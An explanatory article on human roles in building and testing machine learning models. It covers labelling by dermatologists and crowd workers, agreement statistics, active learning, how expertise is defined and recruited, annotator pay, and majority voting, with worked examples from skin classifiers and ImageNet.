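# Human roles in training and evaluating machine learning systems, from crowd workers and users to experts

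## Where people enter the training and testing of a model

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People gather the examples, label them with the right answers, correct the model's outputs and decide whether the result is good enough to use. When people do this repeatedly, so that their input keeps changing or checking the model, engineers call it human-in-the-loop machine learning. Some of these people are experts, chosen because they know the subject. Others are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an open online platform and usually have no qualification in the subject. Still others are users, who want the system for their own purposes and whose reactions may serve as feedback. Experts cost far more per hour than crowd workers, so anyone building a model has to decide where experts are needed.

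In the 1970s and 1980s, builders of expert systems interviewed specialists to get the knowledge the systems needed. The team that built MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, questioned physicians and wrote down what it learned as several hundred if-then rules. This was slow and relied on doctors being able to explain their own judgement. Learning from examples removed the need for interviews but required people to supply answers for large numbers of examples. From the mid-2000s, developers could hire people to do this through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For ImageNet, a picture collection first published in 2009, crowd workers checked whether millions of web images matched the names of objects, animals and plants. Since about 2019, much of the human work has gone into language models. People compare or correct a model's outputs, and developers use their judgements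 to train it further.

### A skin classifier from start to finish

Dermatology is a convenient example because it involves nearly every kind of participant. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that takes one to six photographs of a patient's skin, plus 45 items such as age and medical history, and returns a ranked list of likely conditions. The system is old, but the paper records who did what in unusual detail.

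| Stage | Who acted | What they handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Researchers at Google Health, three dermatologists | A list of 26 conditions to recognise |
| Collecting cases | Patients, referring clinicians, medical assistants and nurses with cameras | Photographs and histories from 17 clinical sites |
| Labelling | 43 dermatologists for development cases, a pool of 14 for test cases | Up to three diagnoses per case from each dermatologist |
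| Training | Engineers | The network's design and settings |
| Testing | 18 other clinicians | Rival diagnoses on 963 cases |
| Use (as intended) | Primary care clinicians | Decisions on treatment and referral |

Experts helped define the categories before training began. The labelling tool offered a medical vocabulary with more than 20,000 skin-related terms, and three board-certified dermatologists merged the entries into 421 conditions. They wanted categories specific enough to tell a non-specialist what to do next, so they accepted "alopecia areata" but considered "alopecia" (hair loss) too broad. The researchers then kept the 26 most common conditions and grouped the rest as "Other", which made up 22% of the main test set. When the network chose among these categories, it could not name a condition in "Other", however well it had learned them.

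A label is the answer that someone attaches to an example. Here between one and 29 dermatologists looked at each development case, and the researchers merged their ranked diagnoses into shares by a voting formula. Suppose the votes on one rash come to 0.6 for eczema, 0.3 for psoriasis and 0.1 for ringworm. Those three numbers are the label. The network produces its own probabilities for the same case, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss, in essence

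loss = −Σ q(c) log p(c),

where q(c) is the dermatologists' share for condition c and p(c) is the network's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two sets of numbers match. (The researchers also gave rare conditions extra weight.) So the network learns to reproduce the dermatologists' opinions, doubts included, and has no other access to what was actually wrong with the patient.

A network can also do well on cases it has seen by memorising them, so engineers keep some cases back. They fit the weights on a training set, choose settings on a tuning set, and measure the result on a test set used for neither. (Medical papers often call the test set the validation set.) Liu and colleagues split their data by date, using 14,021 cases from 2010 to 2017 for training and tuning and 3,756 later cases for testing, with no patient in both groups. Three dermatologists judged each test case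 independently, and their combined vote became the reference standard, the labels that count as correct when scoring a model or a person. To qualify, the dermatologists needed US board certification and had to pass a short test showing that they could use the labelling tool.

The classifier's first diagnosis matched the reference standard in 71% of test cases, and one of its first three did in 93%. On the 963 cases that other clinicians also judged, the classifier's first diagnosis was right 67% of the time, against 63% for dermatologists, 45% for primary care physicians and 41% for nurse practitioners. The classifier's narrow lead over dermatologists is harder to interpret than the large gap between dermatologists and the other two groups, because nobody confirmed the diagnoses in the laboratory (doctors rarely biopsy a rash). The 63% is how often dermatologists agreed with a panel of other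 dermatologists, and the classifier had trained on votes merged in the same way, which probably helped it match such a panel. A firmer standard is available for growths. *SkinCon* (2023) draws partly on a collection of images in which biopsies verified every diagnosis. The 2019 ranking has not held everywhere. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study in which a modern general-purpose model beat less experienced clinicians but fell short of expert dermatologists.

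Other teams have divided the work differently. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) recruited members of the public by advertising to Americans searching Google for skin complaints. Those who agreed to take part photographed their own skin and could add their symptoms. Trained staff blacked out faces and tattoos, dermatologists named the conditions, and two non-clinical annotators, one in the United States and one in India, rated skin tone. (An annotator is anyone who attaches labels, ratings or comments to data or to a model's outputs.) Members of the public did their part well, since more than 97.5% of the 5,749 submissions were genuine pictures of skin conditions.

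Patients also supplied details that the dermatologists needed. Dermatologists could offer a diagnosis for 93% of the submissions that had ten self-reported details and three reviewers, but for only 59% of those with no details and one reviewer. Because the number of reviewers also differed, the gap can't be attributed to the patients' details alone. Raters in the two locations produced different distributions of skin-tone ratings for the same images, so the results of a task that requires no medical degree can still depend on who does it.

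People can have a much smaller role once a model is in use. Liu and colleagues meant their list of diagnoses to prompt a clinician, who would still decide. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, described a system called DERM, which is used in 18 NHS hospital trusts in England and discharges people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. A phone app may involve no clinician, leaving the user to take the picture and act on the answer. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) covered a study suggesting that such apps may be unreliable.

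### Agreement and accuracy

Since the reference standard so often consists of people's opinions, researchers usually report how far those people agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much commoner than the others. Take two annotators who each sort 100 photographs into 80 benign and 20 malignant. They give the same answer on 80 of them. But if each had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 68% on average: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for benign, plus 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for malignant. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

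kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had labeled half the photographs benign and half malignant, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on how common each answer is as well as on the annotators.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two annotators who both believe that melanomas are always dark will agree on the pale ones and mislabel them. An annotator can also be accurate despite low agreement. In the example above, the first annotator might be right on all 100 photographs and the second on only 80, but kappa would still be 0.375 and wouldn't show which one to trust. Liu and colleagues found that merging three dermatologists' opinions made the diagnoses more reproducible (0.73, against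 0.62 between individuals, on their own measure). That is a good reason to use panels, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that most dermatologists share when they have only a photograph.

### Who controls the learning

The dermatologists in the Google project labelled whatever cases the clinics had sent, and the network's mistakes did not affect which cases they saw next. By the definition above, this is hardly human-in-the-loop learning. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning: a state of the art* (Mosqueira-Rey et al., 2023) divides the methods that do qualify by who controls the learning: the system in active learning, the system and the person together in interactive machine learning, and the person in machine teaching.

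In active learning the algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. The basic loop runs like this:

1. People label a small starting set, often a random one.
2. The program trains a model on those labels.
3. It scores every unlabelled example by how useful a label would be.
4. It sends the top-scoring examples to the oracle, the source that answers its queries. In the simplest theory this is one person who is never wrong.
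5. It adds the answers to the training set and goes back to step 2, until the money runs out or the model is accurate enough.

The most common score in step 3 measures the model's uncertainty, for instance the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c). A photograph with probabilities of 0.5 benign and 0.5 malignant scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.20, so the dermatologist labels the first photograph. Choosing photographs this way is meant to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

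Whether that works depends on the selection rule. In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) ran nine rules, including random choice, on a pool of about 5,000 images of skin lesions and estimated how many labels each would need to reach 70% accuracy. The best rule needed 1,715 and random choice 4,151. BADGE, a well-known rule that looks for examples that are both uncertain and varied, needed 4,886, more than random choice. These figures are rough forecasts from the early part of each run. For all three rules, the fitted curve levelled off at 100% accuracy, whereas training on the entire pool reached only about 75%. The labels also came from an existing dataset, so the experiment involved no dermatologist who might tire or make mistakes, as real oracles do.

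In interactive machine learning, the person does more than answer queries. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, contrasts it with a project in which machine learning practitioners grouped protein structures, met biochemists to hear what was wrong with the groups, adjusted the settings, and brought a new version to the next meeting. In the interactive process, the model changes immediately after each correction, by a small amount, and only in the respect that the person corrected. The paper's standard example is Crayons, a program for separating an object from its background. The user brushes over a few pixels of each, sees how the program separates the whole image, and adds strokes where it went wrong. The user chooses the next examples by looking at the model's errors, so neither the user nor the model fully controls the choice.

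In one experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, a robot learned new concepts faster when it used active learning than when its teacher chose the examples. But the teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and some reported that they stopped thinking about what they were teaching. People can also learn from training a system. A professional cellist training a program to recognise her bowing gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

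Machine teaching gives people the most control over training. A subject expert, who may know nothing about machine learning, decides what the model should learn, breaks it into parts and selects the examples. A dermatologist might first teach the model to recognise scaling, and then show it pairs of psoriasis and eczema cases that junior doctors tend to confuse.

However, how much control people have is separate from how much they know. A board-certified dermatologist who serves as an oracle has deep knowledge but almost no control. The people who tried Crayons had a good deal of control, even though they had no background in machine learning. Only the definition of machine teaching includes subject knowledge.

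### Sorting the methods by stage

The other common way to organise the field is by the point at which people get involved. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu et al., 2022) uses three categories: processing the data, training and running the model, and building complete systems for some application. It covers language tasks (parsing, summarising, answering questions) and vision tasks (detecting objects, outlining them, restoring damaged images), and finds that in both areas the aim is usually to improve performance.

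These categories don't distinguish people by what they know. The second category alone includes non-experts who answered simple questions to help a program parse sentences, journalists who gave feedback on a rumour detector, trivia enthusiasts who wrote questions to defeat a question-answering system, and specialists who annotated the difficult cases in a set of medical images. These groups are unlikely to be interchangeable. For applications, Wu and colleagues do record whether the human is a supervisor, supervisee, collaborator or user, but these roles don't indicate how much the person knows. They mention expertise mostly in passing, as when they suggest considering a user's credibility when weighting that user's annotations.

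*Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) presents a framework with a column for who takes part. It lists crowd workers, domain experts and the managers of the source data for preparing data, but only AI engineers and domain experts for assessing the finished model. Wang, Guo and Chen advise using crowdsourcing or inviting domain experts to get the labels, but they give no rule for choosing between the two.

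## Who counts as an expert, and how experts are recruited

Before hiring experts, a developer has to decide what makes someone an expert in the task. The criterion could be a medical degree, a job title, twenty years in a trade, a pass in an entrance test or a childhood in a particular neighbourhood, and each would select different people. Machine learning researchers often don't define expertise explicitly. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that involve experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit definition.

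### What researchers report about their experts

The 112 papers came from dblp.org, a bibliography of more than six million computer science publications whose search covers only titles. Díaz and Smith first collected the word pairs that appear most often around "expert" and "expertise". These pairs led to 712 publications, many of them irrelevant. "Expert system", for instance, mostly brought up papers about software that mentioned no human expert. So they kept only variants of "domain expert", "expert knowledge", "non expert" and "human expert", and excluded books, theses, reviews and position papers. For each remaining paper, they recorded why someone counted as an expert, which phase of development that person took part in, and in what role. They split the papers between them, with both coding a tenth, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

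The counts below are for experts, and one paper could fall under several headings.

| Basis | Count | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 51 | No definition, or a circular one such as "an expert in the field" |
| Job | 31 | A post that the person held |
| Education or certification | 30 | A degree, a licence, or training with a tool |
| Work experience | 20 | Time in a field, such as more than ten years of maintaining machines |
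| Official source | 3 | Laws, guidelines or reference works, usually mined automatically |
| Common human ability | 1 | Something that people do easily and machines do not, such as picking up objects |

When a paper did not define expertise, Díaz and Smith tried to infer a definition from the design of the study. One team, for example, had tested its system on "experts in biology", who were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition for 29 papers. The scheme has no category for lived experience, and they found that researchers rarely looked for knowledge gained outside formal education and certification. All these papers had a search term in the title, so one would expect them to define expertise more carefully than most. The search missed papers that discuss expertise but have no search term in the title, so the counts cover only part of the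 field.

The experts' roles were mostly narrow. They supplied data 52 times, usually by labelling examples, though one team recorded medical experts' eye movements as they looked at images. They served as informants 32 times, explaining how an established process works or confirming that some component was valid. They advised on the problem without helping to build the model (as consultants) 18 times, and took part in deciding what the system should do (as designers) four times. Experts also helped with problem formulation (deciding what the model should predict and how people should use it) only four times, and just 18 papers involved them in more than one phase. In the Google skin project, the dermatologists who labelled cases would count as data providers, while the three who helped define the categories acted as designers.

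A larger and newer audit seems to contradict the finding about missing definitions. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covered 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main venues for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They had a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories for every annotation task. A task means one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so a paper can contain several. The papers gave information on the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the 2,667 tasks, but they mentioned training for only 18.7%, reported the annotators' proficiency in the language for 24.0%, and provided usable guidelines for 34.1%.

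Most of the apparent conflict over expertise comes from the coding rules. One answer for the level of expertise was "general language task", for work that needs no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. A paper that described such a task counted as reporting the annotators' expertise even if it gave no information about their background. This answer accounts for 1,061 tasks. Excluding them leaves 1,606 tasks in which expertise might matter, and papers reported it for 1,245 of those, or 78%.

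The form also recorded how much expertise people had, whereas Díaz and Smith had asked what that expertise was based on. A paper could therefore meet the form's criterion by calling its annotators trained linguists, without describing their training. The audit's education category doesn't fill this gap, because the model was instructed to mark education as reported whenever it had coded expertise as high. The samples also differ. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts mention annotation or human evaluation, and such papers probably describe their annotators better than average. Díaz and Smith's papers cover all of machine learning and go back to the 1990s.

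The 86.5% figure is also fairly uncertain. When two people independently coded a sample of 72 tasks, they chose the same level of expertise only 52% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.353). The language model matched the final agreed answer in 53% of cases. People agreed more often, 83% of the time, on whether a paper mentioned training, so it seems safe to say that papers describe who the annotators were more often than how they were trained.

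Papers in which people judged a model's outputs left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers in which people built a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that some of the undescribed judges may have been the papers' own authors. That would matter because human evaluation often supports a paper's main claim, and authors have an interest in the result.

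The audit also shows that the share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19% in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025, while the share done through crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25%.

### What each basis selects for

A degree is the easiest qualification to check, but how much it helps depends on its subject. In *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*, Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) used a design that separates the effect of having a graduate degree from the effect of specializing in the relevant subject. They asked 39 Mechanical Turk workers and 72 scholars, all with graduate degrees, to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). Some pairs were general, such as "television" and "admission", and others came from history, biology or psychology, so a historian counted as a specialist on the history pairs and as an ordinary scholar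 on the biology pairs.

On general pairs, crowd workers and scholars ranked the concepts in nearly the same order. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.91, close to the 0.94 that Sen and colleagues estimated for two samples from the same group. On specialist pairs, the correlation between crowd workers and specialists fell to 0.76. Scholars rating pairs outside their own field correlated at 0.82 with the specialists and at 0.88 with the crowd workers. So people with a graduate degree in another subject agreed with the specialists somewhat more than crowd workers did, but they agreed more with the crowd workers than with the specialists.

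Specialists saw connections that crowd workers missed or did not accept. They rated 4% of specialist pairs at 0, while crowd workers rated 18% at 0. For "sexuality" and "African history", the average rating was 0.60 among crowd workers and 2.80 among historians. Specialists were also more consistent. When a pair came up twice, their ratings changed by 0.26 points on average, against 0.54 for crowd workers, which suggests that they were drawing on definite knowledge. But relatedness has no correct answer to look up, and learning a discipline may partly mean learning to see everything in it as connected. A search tool for historians should probably follow the historians' ratings, but it's less clear that a tool for the general public should.

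The choice of raters also changed how good the software looked. Sen and colleagues trained and tested three relatedness programs on each group's ratings. On the 50 psychology pairs, the program that did best overall reached a correlation of 0.67 with the crowd workers' ratings but only 0.22 with the psychologists', a gap that a developer with only the crowd's ratings would not have seen. The difference was just short of significance in one statistical test and highly significant in another.

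Job titles, like degrees, can be too broad. "Reviewed by doctors" could describe a panel of dermatologists or one of primary care physicians, who did much worse on the Google skin cases.

Requiring years of experience is meant to select people who know things that formal training leaves out. Díaz and Smith describe a project on sepsis that recruited clinicians who had managed patients with the condition and asked them to decide from experience instead of following the guidelines. Counting years is a crude way to find this knowledge, because people learn from experience mainly when they discover whether they were right. An engineer who predicts that a machine will fail usually finds out whether it does, but a dermatologist who diagnoses a rash without a biopsy may never learn whether the diagnosis was correct, and could keep making some of the same mistakes for twenty years.

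An entrance test measures performance directly instead of relying on proxies, but only on the tasks it includes. The crowd workers in Sen and colleagues' study held "master" status, which Amazon gives to people with a record of accurate work, and had passed four check questions, such as one that required them to rate "film" and "movie" as closely related. These careful workers still differed from the historians about history. The Google dermatologists' test likewise covered only the labelling tool.

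Lived experience is the hardest kind of expertise to certify, and the best-documented case for it comes from a small study. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) wanted to detect aggression, loss and substance use in posts by young people connected with gangs in Chicago. Two pairs of annotators labelled the same 1,851 tweets with images. One pair, a man in his early twenties and a woman in her late twenties, came from the community and did outreach work for a local violence-prevention organisation. The other pair were graduate students of social work with professional experience of adolescents, criminal justice or young people of colour. Before they began, the students studied the history of the area and its gang rivalries, spent a week reading the Twitter accounts of 20 users, and had 100 practice labels reviewed.

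The two pairs largely agreed on loss and substance use but differed widely on aggression. The students applied that label to 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, while the community members applied it to 13.4% and 20.3%. When the pairs disagreed about aggression, the community members were the ones who saw it about 95% of the time. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The community members knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation with the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. They also recognised a handmade card as a kind that people send from prison, and a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed.

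Adding more students would probably not have helped. A hand gesture in the picture did not make either student significantly more likely to label a tweet as aggressive, and it caused no unusual disagreement between them. The researchers therefore could not have learned from the students' labels that gestures mattered.

The community members were not necessarily right about every tweet. Nobody checked the labels against later events, and the community members sometimes disagreed with each other and admitted to clicking some wrong labels. The students learned a detailed procedure that made them consider alternative readings, whereas the researchers deliberately gave the community members no definition of aggression, because they wanted to learn one from them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the community members' broader idea of aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest another reason: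 a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the community members knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing a stereotype. Each group had only two people, so the study can't separate these explanations. The prison card and the gestures are still good evidence, because they are specific facts that the students didn't know even after weeks of training.

Political commitment can also set annotators apart. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) cites earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. The activists may be both experts with long exposure to abuse and people with a particular view of what qualifies, which is a good reason to identify such annotators' backgrounds in a dataset's documentation.

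### How crowd workers pass the screening

Researchers who recruit on an open platform start with the platform's filters. A typical filter admits only people whose earlier clients accepted at least 95% of their work. Others restrict workers by country or language. Some researchers add a short qualification test with sample items from the real task. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data, papers mentioned this kind of screening for around six in ten crowdsourced tasks.

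Once work begins, researchers usually check workers by mixing in questions with known answers. If each worker gets five such yes-or-no questions, someone who clicks at random has a (1/2)⁵ chance, about 3%, of getting them all right. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵ chance, about 59%, so requiring a perfect score rejects about four in ten careful workers. Allowing one mistake keeps 92% of careful workers, but also 19% of random clickers. Longer tests separate the two groups better, but researchers must pay for more answers they already have.

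*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes some refinements to checking workers with items whose answers are known. One method gives more of these items to workers who get the first ones wrong, and keeps updating the probability that they are guessing. Other methods infer each worker's skill from the labels alone, without known answers. Researchers can also repeat an item later to see whether a worker gives it the same label. Workers are less consistent than one might hope. In a review of 17 crowdsourced sentiment datasets, their agreement with themselves never exceeded an alpha of 0.8, and in some datasets it was below 0.5. Asking for a short explanation of each answer also seems to be worth doing, even if nobody reads it.

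These checks are good at catching people who aren't trying. They are a poor test of knowledge unless the known items are difficult, and then an expert has to provide the answers first. They also rarely catch a worker who pastes the questions into a chatbot, since the chatbot will usually get the easy ones right.

Thorough screening doesn't guarantee agreement either. Kunilovskaya and colleagues single out one paper for its unusually complete reporting. For that paper, researchers hired 14 people through the freelance site Upwork to label online attacks. Most of the 14 were Indonesian, and nearly all were native or near-native speakers of the language. The researchers screened candidates with example questions, trained them, and gave them extensive guidelines. Still, the three annotators assigned to each comment all agreed on only 49.4% of the comments, with a chance-corrected agreement of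 0.314.

### How researchers recruit experts

With experts the order is different, because the researchers usually have to find them first. A typical process goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers decide what knowledge the task needs and where the people who have it can be found. Sen and colleagues emailed the users of a website on which scholars list their research interests. Patton and colleagues asked the violence-prevention organisation to suggest people who understood the local language and gang activity and were active on Twitter.
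2. They check the basis of the expertise. For a doctor this means a licence or board certificate. For the two community members, a clinical psychologist on the research team confirmed that they knew the community.
3. Candidates do a trial batch, and someone senior goes through it looking for patterns of error.
4. The annotators calibrate: they label the same items separately, compare answers, argue about the differences and revise the guidelines.
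5. They start on the real data, with some items going to more than one person so that the researchers can keep measuring agreement.

Geiger and colleagues carried out the fourth step more thoroughly than most. Five students read the same papers every week, labelled them independently, and met in person to discuss and resolve each disagreement.

Calibration raises agreement by pulling everyone towards one reading of the guidelines. If those guidelines come from people who know less than the experts, calibration can remove the knowledge that the experts were hired for. This is why Patton and colleagues trained the community members only to use the labelling tool. The risk is smaller when the right answer is well defined and the guidelines come from specialists, and calibration is then probably worth the time.

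Expert labelling can also be expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that professors, postdoctoral researchers and students did about €6,300 worth of work to label a reference set of 72 tasks by reading papers in their own field, or nearly €90 for each task kept. Patton and colleagues found that a simple model trained on labels for only 50 tweets could predict fairly well where students and community members would disagree. They suggest that a project might economise by sending only those tweets to the community.

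### The market for professionals

Academic papers often don't report what annotators were paid. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 44% of tasks had no information on whether annotators were compensated, and only 28% had a specific rate. The companies that build language models hire on a much larger scale, often through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit people and organise their work.

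Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, paid them over $85 an hour on average, and paid out more than $1.5 million a day. These figures imply an average of about 35 minutes of paid work per contractor per day. Many contractors must therefore have been waiting for work or working only a few hours a week, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to what a typical contractor earned.

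The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Applicants were interviewed by a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took one test on financial statements and another on modelling. Applicants were considered because of their banking experience, but selected on their test results. Demand has also moved away from generalists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 of the people who annotated data for its chatbot, shortly after asking staff to take tests in various subjects. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

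High pay doesn't necessarily mean secure work. People in this market usually work as independent contractors, project by project. Some have sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, alleging that the companies should have treated them as employees. The work has also become more demanding, since many professionals now write the rubrics (lists of criteria) used to grade a model's answers, as well as labelling examples.

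### Whether the work deskills experts

Paying experts well does not resolve the complaint that their tasks are too narrow. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The experts included farmers and radiologists. The developers treated them mainly as data collectors, gave them standardised, repetitive tasks, and blamed bad data on people they saw as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant. Many responded with stricter discipline. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that this deskills local experts for the benefit of the AI system, and that developers should make them full technical partners in creating the datasets and models.

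Díaz and Smith also found that experts supplied data or information more often (84 instances) than they acted as consultants or designers (22). They add that papers rarely mentioned pay, although most of the experts belonged to professions with good incomes and status.

"Deskilling" covers two claims here, one better supported than the other. The first is that a project uses only a small part of what its experts know. The interviews and the counts both support this, though researchers may have consulted experts informally without recording it. The second is that experts lose skills or standing as a result. Interviews with developers are good evidence of how developers talk about experts, but they can't show that a radiologist reads scans any worse after a month of labelling them. That would require measuring the same people over time.

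Narrow roles also have some advantages. A test set needs labels from people who judge each case independently, and an expert who has helped design the system may judge it too leniently. Deeper involvement is also slow. Díaz and Smith cite a project on physicians' clinical notes in which the team had to analyse the data in several ways and teach the physicians about the system's goals before they got usable labels. Some experts would presumably also prefer a few hours of paid labelling to this longer involvement.

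Developers who set out to use only data sometimes end up relying on experts' knowledge as well. In their best-known study, Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman spent two years observing the development of a hiring system. The developers had meant to exclude human recruiters from the process, but they finished with a practice that combined the algorithm with the recruiters' knowledge. The newsletter post *Are data scientists erasing domain experts* takes the three researchers' work to suggest that the answer is no, though it depends on what one means by "domain experts" and "erasing".

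The most persuasive part of the complaint is the practical point that projects that use experts only as labellers can miss information that is easy to collect. In the Chicago study, the labels showed that the community members saw far more aggression, and that this was related to hand gestures. The labels could not show what the gestures meant, and the prison card and the dead rappers appeared too rarely to be detected statistically. The researchers learned about all of these from two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each.

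## Labels from crowds compared with labels from experts

Because experts cost more, developers often pay several crowd workers to label each example, then keep the most common answer. Whether this is as good as asking an expert depends mostly on why the workers make mistakes. If one worker slips at random, the others will usually outvote the mistake, but workers who all lack the same knowledge will tend to give the same wrong answer, and paying more of them won't help.

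### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

There are ten ways for exactly three of the five annotators to be right and five ways for exactly four to be right. If each annotator is right independently with probability p = 0.70, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority vote is right with probability 0.84. For p = 0.40 the total is 0.32, so the vote is less accurate than a single annotator.

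| Annotators voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each always right on half the questions, right 40% of the time on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The last column is probably the most realistic picture of a crowd without expertise. These annotators are right 70% of the time on average, like those in the first column, but they find the same questions hard. Voting lowers their accuracy, which would fall to 50% with enough votes. So a developer who knows only a crowd's average accuracy can't tell whether extra votes will help.

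When a question has more than two possible answers, a crowd's most common answer can be right even if fewer than half the workers choose it, as long as their mistakes are scattered. If 40% of workers name the right species of sparrow and the rest spread their guesses over 36 others, the right species easily gets the most votes, but it loses if 45% choose the same lookalike. Workers' answers can also lack independence for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, if five workers paste it into the same chatbot, their answers together count as roughly one opinion.

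### Five language tasks

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They paid Mechanical Turk workers for ten labels on every item in five tasks that already had reference labels. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotions in headlines | 100 headlines, 7 scales | Correlation of 0.69 with the experts | 0.60 for one expert |
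| Rating how similar two words are | 30 pairs | Correlation of 0.952 with the reference | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% and 96% of different portions |
| Deciding which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% correct | No expert figure |
| Choosing the meaning of "president" | 177 sentences | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

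Only the headline task shows how many workers it takes to match an expert. Raters scored each headline for six emotions and for how positive it was overall. Six people had already scored the headlines for the original dataset, and each one's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with the others'. The correlation was 0.43 for a single crowd worker and 0.61 for the average of four workers. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

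On this task, matching one expert with crowd labels is cheaper if each crowd label costs less than a quarter as much as an expert label. However, this compares the average of four workers with a single expert. Averaging reduces random error for experts too, so four experts would presumably have beaten four workers.

"Expert" was also used loosely, for whoever had made the existing labels, with no common credential or test. For word similarity, the reference ratings came from 38 subjects in a 1991 study. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn, and they simplified the event-ordering task from fourteen possible relations to two. The results are therefore good evidence that crowds can replace trained annotators when the task relies on knowledge that most fluent speakers share, but they provide little evidence about tasks that need specialist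 knowledge.

Sometimes the crowd was right where the reference label was wrong. They differed on only one sentence containing the word "president". The reference label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against it.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the headline ratings. On five of the seven scales, training on one set of worker labels produced a better program than training on one expert's labels. They suggest this is because a set of worker labels mixes several people's biases, while an expert's labels all carry the same bias. That is plausible, but both programs were poor, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12 with the reference, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

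### How ImageNet's workers came to agree on wrong labels

To build the *ImageNet* picture collection, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) typed the names of each category into several image search engines, in English and four other languages. They put the accuracy of such results at around 10%, so they needed people to filter them. Mechanical Turk workers saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object.

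The number of votes a picture needed depended on its category. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a first sample of pictures, and Deng and colleagues used these votes to estimate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% probability that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. An independent group checked 80 categories and found that, on average, 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

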